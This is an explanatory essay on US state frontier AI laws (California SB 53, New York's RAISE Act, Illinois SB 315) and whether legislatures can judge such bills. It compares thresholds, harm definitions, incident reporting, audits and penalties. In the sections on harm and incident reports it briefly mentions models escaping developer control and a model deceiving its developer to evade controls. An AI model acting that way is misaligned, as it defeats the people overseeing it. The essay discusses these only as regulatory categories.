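# Can US state legislatures tell serious frontier AI bills from weak ones?

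## State legislatures and frontier AI bills

State legislatures, not Congress, passed the first American laws on the most capable AI models. California and New York enacted theirs in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. The legislators who voted on these laws spend most of their time on budgets, schools, roads and insurance, and few have a technical background. Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year, and MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* notes that those of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold a regular session only every second year. Whether such legislatures can tell a serious frontier AI bill from a weak one is an open question. A serious bill sets duties that developers could comply with, that a state could enforce, and that would change how developers handle severe risks. A weak bill fails to do this because it is poorly drafted or requires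 nothing of substance.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Statutes need a more precise test than "most capable", so the state laws use the amount of computation as a proxy for capability, which is much harder to measure. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), a law firm's survey, gives the definition as a model that a developer trains on broad data, that suits a wide range of tasks, and that took more than 10^26 computational operations to develop. AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026) reports that New York's amended law also sets a revenue threshold, counting a company as a "large frontier developer" only if its revenue is above 500 million dollars. A company can check both numbers quickly, but the legislature has to make a technical judgement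 about whether they are the right ones.

Frontier AI bills address catastrophic harms. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes California's law as covering outcomes, such as the release of weapons of mass destruction, that cause more than fifty deaths or more than one billion dollars in damage in a single incident. These outcomes also include large cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control. A legislator weighing a bill on deepfakes can ask constituents what happened to them, but no AI model has yet caused harm on the scale frontier bills address. Supporters of these bills therefore have to argue from laboratory tests and forecasts.

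The three most important laws are from California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53, from Senator Scott Wiener, requires developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and reduce severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, from Assemblymember Alex Bores, now closely follows California's text and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly outside audit (Brennen 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*).

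### The path of a bill

Every bill has a sponsor, the member who introduces it. The idea may be the member's own, or an agency, company or advocacy group may supply it with the text already written. The sponsor and the sponsor's aides have the first chance to notice if the bill imposes a duty that makes no sense, but they are less likely to find fault with the bill because they want it to pass.

Nonpartisan lawyers in a drafting office then put the request into statutory language. They can catch undefined terms, clashes with existing law and constitutional problems, but judging whether an AI company could do what the bill requires is mostly outside their job. Some undefined terms still get through. Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) gives the example of New York's AB 8962, which would require news outlets to disclose their use of generative AI to "news media workers" but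 does not define the term.

Legislatures have the best chance of catching a bill's mistakes in committee. The chair decides whether the bill gets a hearing, staff may write an analysis, and opponents have a strong incentive to point out flaws publicly. Members can amend the bill or let it die, and most bills do die at some stage. Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, found that 846 of the 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025 had not become law by August because they never reached a committee, stalled, lost a floor vote or were vetoed. Other bills are narrowed. Texas's broad AI bill of 2025 lost many of its duties on private companies before passage, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Connecticut's SB 2 began as a sweeping framework for "high-risk" AI, but the state senate passed a much reduced version, which still failed to become law, according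 to Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) in *The State of State AI*. Such amendments may mean that somebody found an error, but they may equally mean that the sponsors needed votes.

The whole chamber votes on the floor, and most members voting did not attend the hearing. They have a summary, the committee's recommendation and whatever their colleagues tell them. The bill then goes through the same steps in the second chamber (only Nebraska has a single chamber), where new committee members have a chance to read it. Both chambers must agree on identical text, and legislators spend the least time reading changes made in the last days of a session to reach that agreement.

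The governor's lawyers and agencies read the bill next, as people who may have to carry it out. A governor can sign or veto the bill, and can also bargain over it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature would amend it afterwards, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan recount. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, expressed reservations when he signed SB 205, the state's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, and asked the legislature to revise it. Several attempts to revise it failed in 2025, and the legislature postponed the law instead.

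The enforcing agency, usually the attorney general's office, is the last to examine a law, when its lawyers find out whether they could prove a violation in court. By then, companies' lawyers are also reading it closely. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's law, the federal Justice Department joined the challenge, and a court put enforcement on hold. In May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one. The original version never took effect, and the faults Governor Polis had in mind when he signed it took two years to correct.

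### How many AI bills, and how few on frontier models

Frontier AI bills reach legislators alongside many other AI bills. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 634 AI bills in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. In 2026 nearly every state with an active session had some, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a release from a technology trade association. Trackers differ on the number of bills in 2026. On 20 March, *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (Free State Foundation, 2026) cited over 800 so far that year, from the tracker of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' own association. In the same month, MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) listed 1,561.

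| Source of the count | Period | Bills | What the count takes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2025 | 1,208 | Anything related to AI |
| Winters and Weiland, from Vanderbilt's database | 2025, to August | 1,065 | Anything related to AI |
| Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, from NCSL | 2025 | 589 | Bills on the private sector |
| Gluck and colleagues | 2025 | 210 | Bills likely to affect companies that build or use AI |
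| Winters and Weiland, from a privacy association's tracker | 2025, to July | 56 | Private-sector bills that apply across industries |
| Free State Foundation, from NCSL | 2026, to 20 March | over 800 | Anything related to AI |
| MultiState | 2026, to March | 1,561 | Anything related to AI |

Much of the variation in counts of state AI bills comes from differences in which bills are included. Gluck and colleagues, at the Future of Privacy Forum, left out bills that mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections and farming. Broader counts don't exclude these bills, and many of the bills they include are barely about AI. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports that nearly 400 of 1,500 bills in NCSL's database had nothing to do with AI. For Colorado, CAID (2026), which tracks state AI legislation, lists 108 AI-related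 bills since 2021, only 38 of which have AI as their main subject.

Most states run two-year legislative sessions, so a bill from 2025 can still be pending in 2026, and a tracker may or may not count it again. This probably explains part of the gap between the two figures for March 2026, though neither source gives enough detail to confirm it.

Sources also disagree on how many AI laws states have enacted. For 2025, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives a total of roughly 100, MultiState gives 144, Brennen gives 159, and Winters and Weiland give 219. For the first half of 2026, Brennen counts 109 laws in 29 states, while Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026) reports 84 in 27.

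These totals have been used to argue for a single federal standard. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, citing "1,200" state bills in making that argument. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went through the bills behind an earlier version of that number in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* (2025). He judged that roughly 40% were not really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirement on AI developers. He wrote that he would be surprised if more than 40 or so bills a year mattered for frontier development.

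Even 40 may be too high a count of the bills that set out to regulate frontier models. Gluck and colleagues classed 2.9% of the 210 bills, or about six, under frontier and foundation models, and 5.4% under a separate "AI safety" category. In 2026, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found bills on catastrophic risk in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. By July only the Illinois legislature had passed one, though Connecticut had enacted one part of the California and New York model, its whistleblower protection. Most state legislators have probably never cast a floor vote on a frontier bill.

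The AI bills that state legislatures do vote on are much milder. Of the 144 laws in MultiState's count for 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes and 22 bound only public bodies. Another 27, or 19%, contained no mandate and typically set up or extended a task force to study AI. Only 28, including the two frontier laws, put specific duties on private developers or deployers. No tracker gives a clear count of bills that only create task forces. Gluck and colleagues put "task force" bills at 7.5% of their total even though their stated method excludes such bills, so the share among all AI bills could well be higher.

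AI bills are a small share of state legislatures' work. Winters and Weiland put the number of state bills on all subjects at nearly 250,000 in a year, so a thousand AI bills are about 0.4% of the total. The half-dozen frontier AI bills of 2025 were about one in every 40,000 bills.

### The disagreement over legislators' judgement

In an online exchange among people who want frontier regulation, one participant was confident that legislators in New York and California and their staffers are "smart enough to distinguish" a good bill from the sloppy AI bills they usually see. The participant said these legislators already wanted to regulate the big AI companies, and that nobody had needed high-powered lobbyists, as far as the participant knew. Another participant credited the sponsors, arguing that one legislator who understands the subject is worth far more than none because that person can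 introduce a bill. This participant said Wiener and Bores got their bills passed without a majority of colleagues who understood the problem.

These two theories predict different outcomes. If the whole chamber can judge frontier bills, a bad one should fail in Sacramento or Albany even when a popular member sponsors it. If the other members relied on the sponsor's judgement, the same chamber might pass a bad bill as readily as a good one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act fit both theories, since each had a sponsor who knew the field.

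Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, is much less impressed with typical state lawmaking. He argued in the 2025 Hyperdimensional essay *What's up with the States?* that most lawmakers who write AI bills mean no harm but act from an urge "to do something about AI". His main example is Illinois's HB 1806, a 2025 law that bars anyone from offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law defines therapy to include services designed to improve a person's mental health. Ball could not see how a developer would comply if, for example, a user told a chatbot that they felt lonely and asked for help with their mood, and he concluded that the drafters "do not know what they are doing".

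Other readers of the Illinois law are less worried about it. Gluck and colleagues thought it might require developers to add guardrails against using general-purpose models for therapy, which would be burdensome but possible. Manatt Health reports that several states' 2026 bills on AI in clinical care drew heavily on the Illinois framework. Ball's best example of incompetence may be a workable law that he dislikes, but if he is right about it, other states have copied a drafting error into their bills.

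In 2025, Ball thought the great majority of AI bills were harmless and only several dozen regulated anything. In January 2026 he wrote in Hyperdimensional that this was "no longer the case", and cited a Missouri bill on labelling AI-made images whose definition of AI could plausibly cover a camera's autofocus. The Free State Foundation makes the related complaint that lawmakers have had little chance to study the costs and benefits of regulating such a new technology.

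Yet Ball exempts the frontier bills from most of this. He called SB 53 and the RAISE Act technically sophisticated and mostly realistic about what developers can do. He and the optimist in the online exchange therefore agree about the two best-known cases. They disagree about whether one can generalize from those cases to other legislation, and two laws with expert sponsors are too little evidence to decide that.

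Bills without such a sponsor would provide better evidence. Committee amendments would also help if they fixed technical faults rather than made concessions to an opponent, as would staff analyses that warned of a defect before the vote. Assessing Ball's claim about motives would require knowing whether sponsors could name the harm their bill addressed and explain how its duties would reduce it. A record of laws that legislatures had to rewrite would help show how well they were drafted, but not why anyone sponsored them.

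The failure of a weak bill doesn't by itself show that legislators recognized its flaws. According to Ball, lawmakers in nearly 20 states considered versions of Colorado's discrimination law, and almost all of those bills failed. Legislators may have seen the flaws themselves, but they had also watched Colorado struggle, and Gluck and colleagues describe strong opposition from industry and free-market groups. It is also unclear why some states propose few AI bills. Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* suggests that these states may oppose regulation on principle or may lack the capacity to write it. A weak frontier bill could likewise die in committee because a legislator read it carefully or because the session ended.

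## What separates a serious frontier AI bill from a weak one

A serious frontier AI bill has eight parts: scope, a definition of harm, duties on developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, outside verification, enforcement, and a way to keep the law up to date. For each part, a reader can ask whether a developer could comply, whether the state could prove a breach, and whether the requirement would change what the developer does. Because a bill can be strong on some parts and weak on others, this test produces a list of faults rather than a grade.

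The three enacted laws show how legislatures have handled each part. California's is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). In New York, *A. 9449* replaced the original text of the RAISE Act, and Governor Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Part | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
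|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Over 10^26 training operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Same | Same |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Same, with a description "in detail" | Same, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
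| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation, with court remedies | No section | Ban on retaliation |
| Outside verification | None | None | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Updating | Yearly advice on the definitions from 2027 | Rulemaking power; yearly reports from 2028 | Yearly reports from 2029 |

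### Scope and the compute threshold

A company should be able to tell from a law's scope whether the law applies to it, preferably before it starts to train a model. Vermont's H.341 (2025–2026) concerns "inherently dangerous" AI systems, and a company can't apply a phrase like that unless it is defined by something the company can measure. The three enacted laws use a threshold of 10^26 training operations, where an operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

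Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the estimate counts only the active ones.

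Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, which is 10% below the 10^26 threshold. With 40 trillion tokens, the same model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and all three laws cover it. The model reaches the threshold at about 33 trillion tokens. A company can easily do this calculation before it rents any chips, which is the main attraction of a compute threshold.

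All three statutes also count the computation a developer uses for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications." (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples; in reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones.) Without this clause, a company could stop the first run at 9 × 10^25 operations, call the rest of the training something else, and avoid being covered by the law.

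The clause doesn't specify whether the computing used to generate reinforcement learning data counts toward the threshold. Suppose the company with the 9 × 10^25 model then trains it by reinforcement learning on 3 trillion tokens that the model itself produced. The training adds 9 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. But generating each token took about two operations per parameter, or another 3 × 10^24 in all, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26, just above it. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes both steps, but no statute makes this explicit. Few models will be this close to the threshold, and a one-sentence regulation could settle the question.

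The threshold's larger weakness is that a model can be very capable without much training computation of its own. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and give it much of the large model's skill. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, 6% of the threshold, and the definitions don't add the computation used to train the large model. Better training methods also produce more capability from the same number of operations. The statutes count only training computation, though a model often performs better when it runs for longer on each question.

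Another gap is the treatment of companies that modify someone else's model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count a company as a frontier developer if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model. A company that downloads another developer's frontier model and retrains it with a tenth of that compute probably falls outside both definitions. SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning a covered model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill put that threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations. For the 500-billion-parameter example, that means training on about 10 trillion more tokens.

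SB 1047 also required that training cost more than $100 million, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the RAISE Act did too at first. As computing gets cheaper, a cost test exempts more models because $100 million buys more operations, while a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations covers more companies. A cost test is also harder for outsiders to check, because SB 1047 relied on the developer's own reasonable assessment of market prices.

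The enacted laws instead limit the burden on small companies by reserving the heaviest duties for companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Investment does not count as revenue, so a laboratory that had raised several billion dollars but sold almost nothing would avoid those duties even if it trained a model as capable as any other. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

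### The definition of harm

The definition of harm determines which risks a developer has to look for. Under all three laws, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to harm above the casualty or damage threshold. The harm must also occur in an incident where the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

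A case has to meet both halves of this definition, which is easy to misread. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from an organisation that specialises in technology law, lists the casualties and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. On that reading, a model that briefly escaped its developer's control and hurt nobody would pose a catastrophic risk, but under the statute's wording it would do so only if the escape could foreseeably lead to mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

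A bill's wording on causation probably matters more than its casualty threshold. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but no developer can forecast a disaster precisely enough for the difference between 50 and 100 to change its plans. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the earlier RAISE bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. A 1% chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic is foreseeable and material but not probable, so a developer could have found such a risk and had no duty to act on it.

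The phrase "single incident" excludes losses spread across many smaller incidents. If criminals used a model for 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. The laws also exclude harm from information that is available elsewhere in similar form, and losses from falls in share prices. Both exclusions make the definition easier to apply. A bill without them could hold a developer responsible for harm from a chemistry fact found in any library, or for a stock market decline.

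### What developers must do

A large frontier developer's main duty is to write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten topics. In the framework, the developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone who copies them run the model), and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

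A competent company can comply with all of these duties, and the state can check most of them by looking at a website. It is less clear how much the duties change what developers do. The statutes list topics that a developer must address but let the developer decide what counts as a dangerous capability and what to do about it. One of the ten topics is the use of third parties to assess risks, and a developer could apparently satisfy that requirement by explaining that it makes little use of them.

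The law makes the framework enforceable, since a large developer pays a penalty if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. But a vague framework is hard to breach, so a cautious company lawyer will advise promising less. A developer may also weaken its framework at any time without official approval, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

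California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. The New York legislature tightened the wording slightly, requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. This would at least give an attorney general a basis for objecting if a company published two pages of generalities.

None of the three laws prohibits a developer from releasing a dangerous model. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed came closer, because it required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster.

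A bill can also demand too much by requiring a result that nobody can guarantee. If a bill required proof that a model could never help build a weapon, a developer could not comply, because testing can find a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reporting is meant to alert the state to problems before they become disasters. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. When the period starts matters as much as its length, because a company that avoids investigating may never "discover" an incident. In New York and Illinois, the period also starts when a developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to avoid reporting by not investigating.

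The definition of a critical safety incident limits what companies must report. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights, all three laws count the theft as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Until someone is hurt, the company need not report it as a critical safety incident, although this is when a warning would help most. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. The laws also require companies to notify the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death, but only if the event already counts as an incident.

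One category of reportable incident does not require an injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, the developer must report it. The duty applies only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This is the most forward-looking clause in the three laws, but it works only if the developer recognises the deception.

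California's law defines "critical safety incident" twice. Under the definition in its labour-law chapter, which protects whistleblowers, a theft of model weights also counts if it damages property or causes its loss. Employees who manage the risk of these incidents therefore work with a broader definition than the one that governs the company's reports to the state. It is hard to tell from the text whether the drafters intended this.

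Whistleblower protection matters because the state sees mostly what developers choose to write down. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger, and requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

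The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three statutes, lists stronger whistleblower protection as one of the Illinois law's additions. Illinois employees may also report to the state's emergency management agency. But the Illinois section lacks California's rules on the burden of proof and attorney's fees, so a dismissed employee would probably have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

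### Outside verification

In California and New York, the main evidence that a developer follows its framework comes from the developer itself. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees Illinois's yearly outside audit as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk towards asking them to show that their processes work.

Under the Illinois rules, neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety, and it gets access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

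The auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section, which mostly means whether it followed its own framework. A developer that followed a weak framework would get a clean report.

The state may also see less than the auditor. Under the law, the attorney general and the emergency agency receive a redacted report, and if they ask for access, the developer may still redact it. A later clause exempts any unredacted report "in the possession of" those offices from public disclosure, but the audit section never requires a developer to give them one.

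An audit mandate like this can fail if nobody is qualified to carry it out. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise. How the state might license auditors is a question of enforcement after passage.

### Penalties and who can impose them

A serious bill has penalties that are large enough to deter violations and that apply to the companies that owe the duties. In California, New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The maximum for later violations in New York and Illinois is $3 million, or 0.6%. These sums are trivial for the biggest developers, so their compliance depends on wanting to avoid embarrassment and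 legal costs and to stay on good terms with a regulator.

Under all three laws, smaller frontier developers face no civil penalty, even for concealing a critical safety incident. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report such incidents, publish basic facts about a new model and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses apply only to *large* frontier developers.

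New York and Illinois add a cheap and useful requirement that large developers file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company's owners and a contact person, and the companies share the cost of running the scheme. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day. The state at least learns which developers are subject to the law, which the attorney general would otherwise have to work out from estimates of what they spend on computing.

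### Keeping the law up to date

The numerical thresholds in a frontier AI law will become outdated faster than the rest of the law. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the main definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass a bill to adopt them. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that a definition applies to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those are good criteria for any threshold.

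SB 1047 would have gone further by having a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, set the compute threshold itself from 2027, according to the committee's analysis. This is quicker, and it gives an agency the power to decide who the law covers.

The New York legislature chose something in between. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider additional reporting requirements. The office could probably decide how to count operations in reinforcement learning, but the Act does not say the office can replace the 10^26 figure.

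In Illinois, the emergency agency must recommend updates in a yearly report. Another bill from the same session, the *AI Safety Measures Act* (SB 3312), directed the state's technology department to review the definitions. SB 315 as enacted does not require such a review.

All three laws also allow for changes in federal law by letting a developer meet some state duties through an equivalent federal standard. In California and New York, the agency "may" designate such standards. In Illinois, the agency "shall" designate one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet four conditions, including a requirement for comparable outside audits, so it cannot comply if no federal document meets all four.

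### Circular and missing definitions

A bill can have sensible thresholds and still fail because its definitions don't work together. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025), a report from the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, describes a way to check this by computer. Its dataset contains 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025.

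Pham and colleagues' method turns a single bill's definitions into a graph. Each defined term is a point, with arrows to the defined terms its definition uses. If the arrows lead from a term back to itself, the definitions are circular. The researchers found a loop of three definitions in the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress. They caution that some loops need only a small clarification, while others leave an ambiguity that a company could use as a loophole.

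The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act shows how circular definitions can matter. It defines a "consumer report" as certain information that a "consumer reporting agency" communicates, and a "consumer reporting agency" as a business that assembles information to furnish "consumer reports". A firm that sells files on people can argue that it is not an agency because its files are not consumer reports, and that they are not consumer reports because it is not an agency. The definitions alone don't settle whether the Act covers the firm, though courts can decide by looking at what the firm does.

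SB 53 passes this check. "Large frontier developer" depends on "frontier developer", which depends on "frontier model", which depends on "foundation model", which depends on "artificial intelligence model", where the chain stops. The graph also shows that "frontier model" is the definition to read most carefully, because five other definitions use it directly, including those of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. A mistake in its compute threshold would spread through nearly the whole law.

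Besides loops, a bill can contain undefined terms, which appear in its duties or penalties but have no point on the graph. The RAISE Act and SB 315 both penalise anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement, but neither law defines that term. They define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", and the drafters presumably meant a frontier model belonging to such a developer. The same mistake appears in both laws, which suggests that one text came from the other.

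Wrong cross-references cause a similar problem. New York exempts developers' reports on internal use from public-records requests if they are made under section 1421, but section 1422 requires them. Illinois exempts employee reports "made under Section 30", but its whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. A judge would probably see what the legislature meant. Until one does, an employee deciding whether to report a danger can't be quite sure that the report will stay confidential.

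Careful proofreading would have caught all of these, but long bills are harder to proofread. Of the bills that Pham and colleagues collected, 245 (about 14%) ran to more than 5,000 words.

### Duties that the technology cannot meet

Too few frontier AI bills exist to show how often legislators require the impossible. Bills on labelling AI-generated content provide more evidence, since they also impose technical duties that depend on a young technology. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examines bills and laws on watermarks (detectable patterns embedded in AI-generated text, images or sound) and related tools such as metadata labels.

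The team searched legislation trackers and official repositories for documents published between January 2022 and January 2025. They ended up with 43, mostly from the US states and Congress, of which 36 were rejected bills and seven enacted laws. Two researchers worked through a sample together and built a list of 56 codes for what the texts covered, such as whether a text explained how to detect a mark and whether it distinguished the company that makes the tool from the person who checks the content. Their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and they then coded the remaining documents separately.

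Many of the problems began with how the bills defined basic terms. Six bills did not define AI, and one borrowed a definition from New York's Board of Elections. Some defined AI as technology that creates new content, which is only one branch of the field. Few bills explicitly discussed the models that produce the content.

Fábrega and colleagues also found critical mismatches between the policy texts and what the technology can do, and they stress that every available tool has important technical limits. For example, taking a screenshot of an image discards its metadata, and rewording a marked text with another program can remove the mark. A company could therefore comply with a duty to mark content when its system produces it, but not with a duty to ensure that the mark survives everything users do afterwards. A bill that calls both duties "watermarking" may impose the second when its sponsor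 intended only the first. A mark is also of little use unless somebody has a tool to detect it.

A bill can be serious even if it requires something companies don't already do. Fábrega and colleagues note that OpenAI reportedly decided in 2024 not to watermark ChatGPT's output, partly because doing so might reduce use of the product. A law may be needed when companies can do something but would rather not. To tell whether companies are unwilling or unable to comply, a legislator needs advice from someone who understands the technology and doesn't work for those companies.

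The study covers a related field, and most of the documents it examines never became law, but it shows that legislators introduce technical mandates without settling what the technical terms mean.

### Poor drafting and low ambition

A bill can be weak because its wording doesn't do what the sponsor intended, or because the sponsor intended very little. A lawyer can fix the wording without objection, for example by replacing "large frontier model" with a defined term. Making the bill more ambitious, such as by raising the maximum penalty from $1 million to $30 million, would meet opposition.

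A bill that sets up a task force to study AI is often well drafted but demands nothing of developers. Pham and colleagues found that roughly 30% of the bills they studied focused on creating task forces, a larger share than trackers of state bills suggest. An ambitious bill might instead forbid any AI system that could cause harm, but no company could comply with it, and an attorney general would have to choose arbitrarily whom to sue.

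A reader can't tell from the text alone whether some faults are mistakes or deliberate choices. The three legislatures may have left smaller developers outside the penalty clause by oversight, or to spare them, which would fit California's stated aim of not burdening companies behind the frontier. The rule that stolen weights are reportable only after an injury looks like a mistake, because SB 53 lists the security of weights among the topics every framework must cover. But all three laws use the same wording, and someone may have bargained for it.

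Drafting errors that remain in a bill when it becomes law are evidence that nobody read it closely enough, whereas a low penalty may mean that legislators understood the bill very well and preferred a mild one.

### The dispute over what counts as serious

People who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe still disagree about how precise and demanding a bill must be. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) defends SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act against criticism from Kevin Frazier, Alan Rozenshtein and Dean Ball. According to Salib, all three favour targeted rules on catastrophic risk in principle but opposed the bills that were proposed.

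Salib reports four objections from Frazier to the RAISE Act: its penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones; the attorney general would have few resources and might use them badly; words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous; and there might not be enough independent auditors. Ball and Rozenshtein had raised mostly similar points against SB 1047, and also argued that the country may not share one state's view of the right trade-off between risk and innovation.

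Salib accepts that these criticisms are not exactly wrong, but he answers that they apply to almost any law. Every statute contains some broad terms, every agency is short of money, and any fixed cost weighs more on a small firm. Broad standards are also useful when nobody yet knows the best precautions, since a duty to act reasonably can adapt, unlike a detailed rule. He adds that the two bills did better than most on the points the critics cared about. They applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on training, left the choice of safeguards to the companies, and barred private lawsuits. He argues that if such bills fail, worse laws or no laws are more likely to follow than better ones.

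He argues persuasively that a critic should compare a bill with the realistic alternatives. But an objection that applies to many laws may still be a strong objection to a particular one. Every regulator has limited resources, but judging whether a safeguard against a novel biological risk was "appropriate" is much harder than judging whether a restaurant kitchen was clean. An office with no technical staff might never bring the case. Under the test used here, that would be a failure of enforcement, even if many other laws have the same problem.

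After SB 1047 failed, California passed SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as "much narrower" and "very light-touch". SB 53 is the better law for someone who worried about vague duties, but the worse one for someone who wanted a duty to prevent disasters. Salib also expected states to copy a well-drafted law rather than write incompatible ones, and so far New York and Illinois have followed California's text closely.

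The amended RAISE Act no longer contains the duty to take "appropriate" safeguards, so Frazier's complaint about ambiguous words mostly no longer applies to it. But the change makes the law easier to criticize for demanding too little. MultiState reports that advocates pushed for outside audits in the earlier laws and did not get them. SB 53 itself gives their side some support, because the legislature found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and a company can meet the duty to report on a new model by including the information in the document it publishes at launch anyway.

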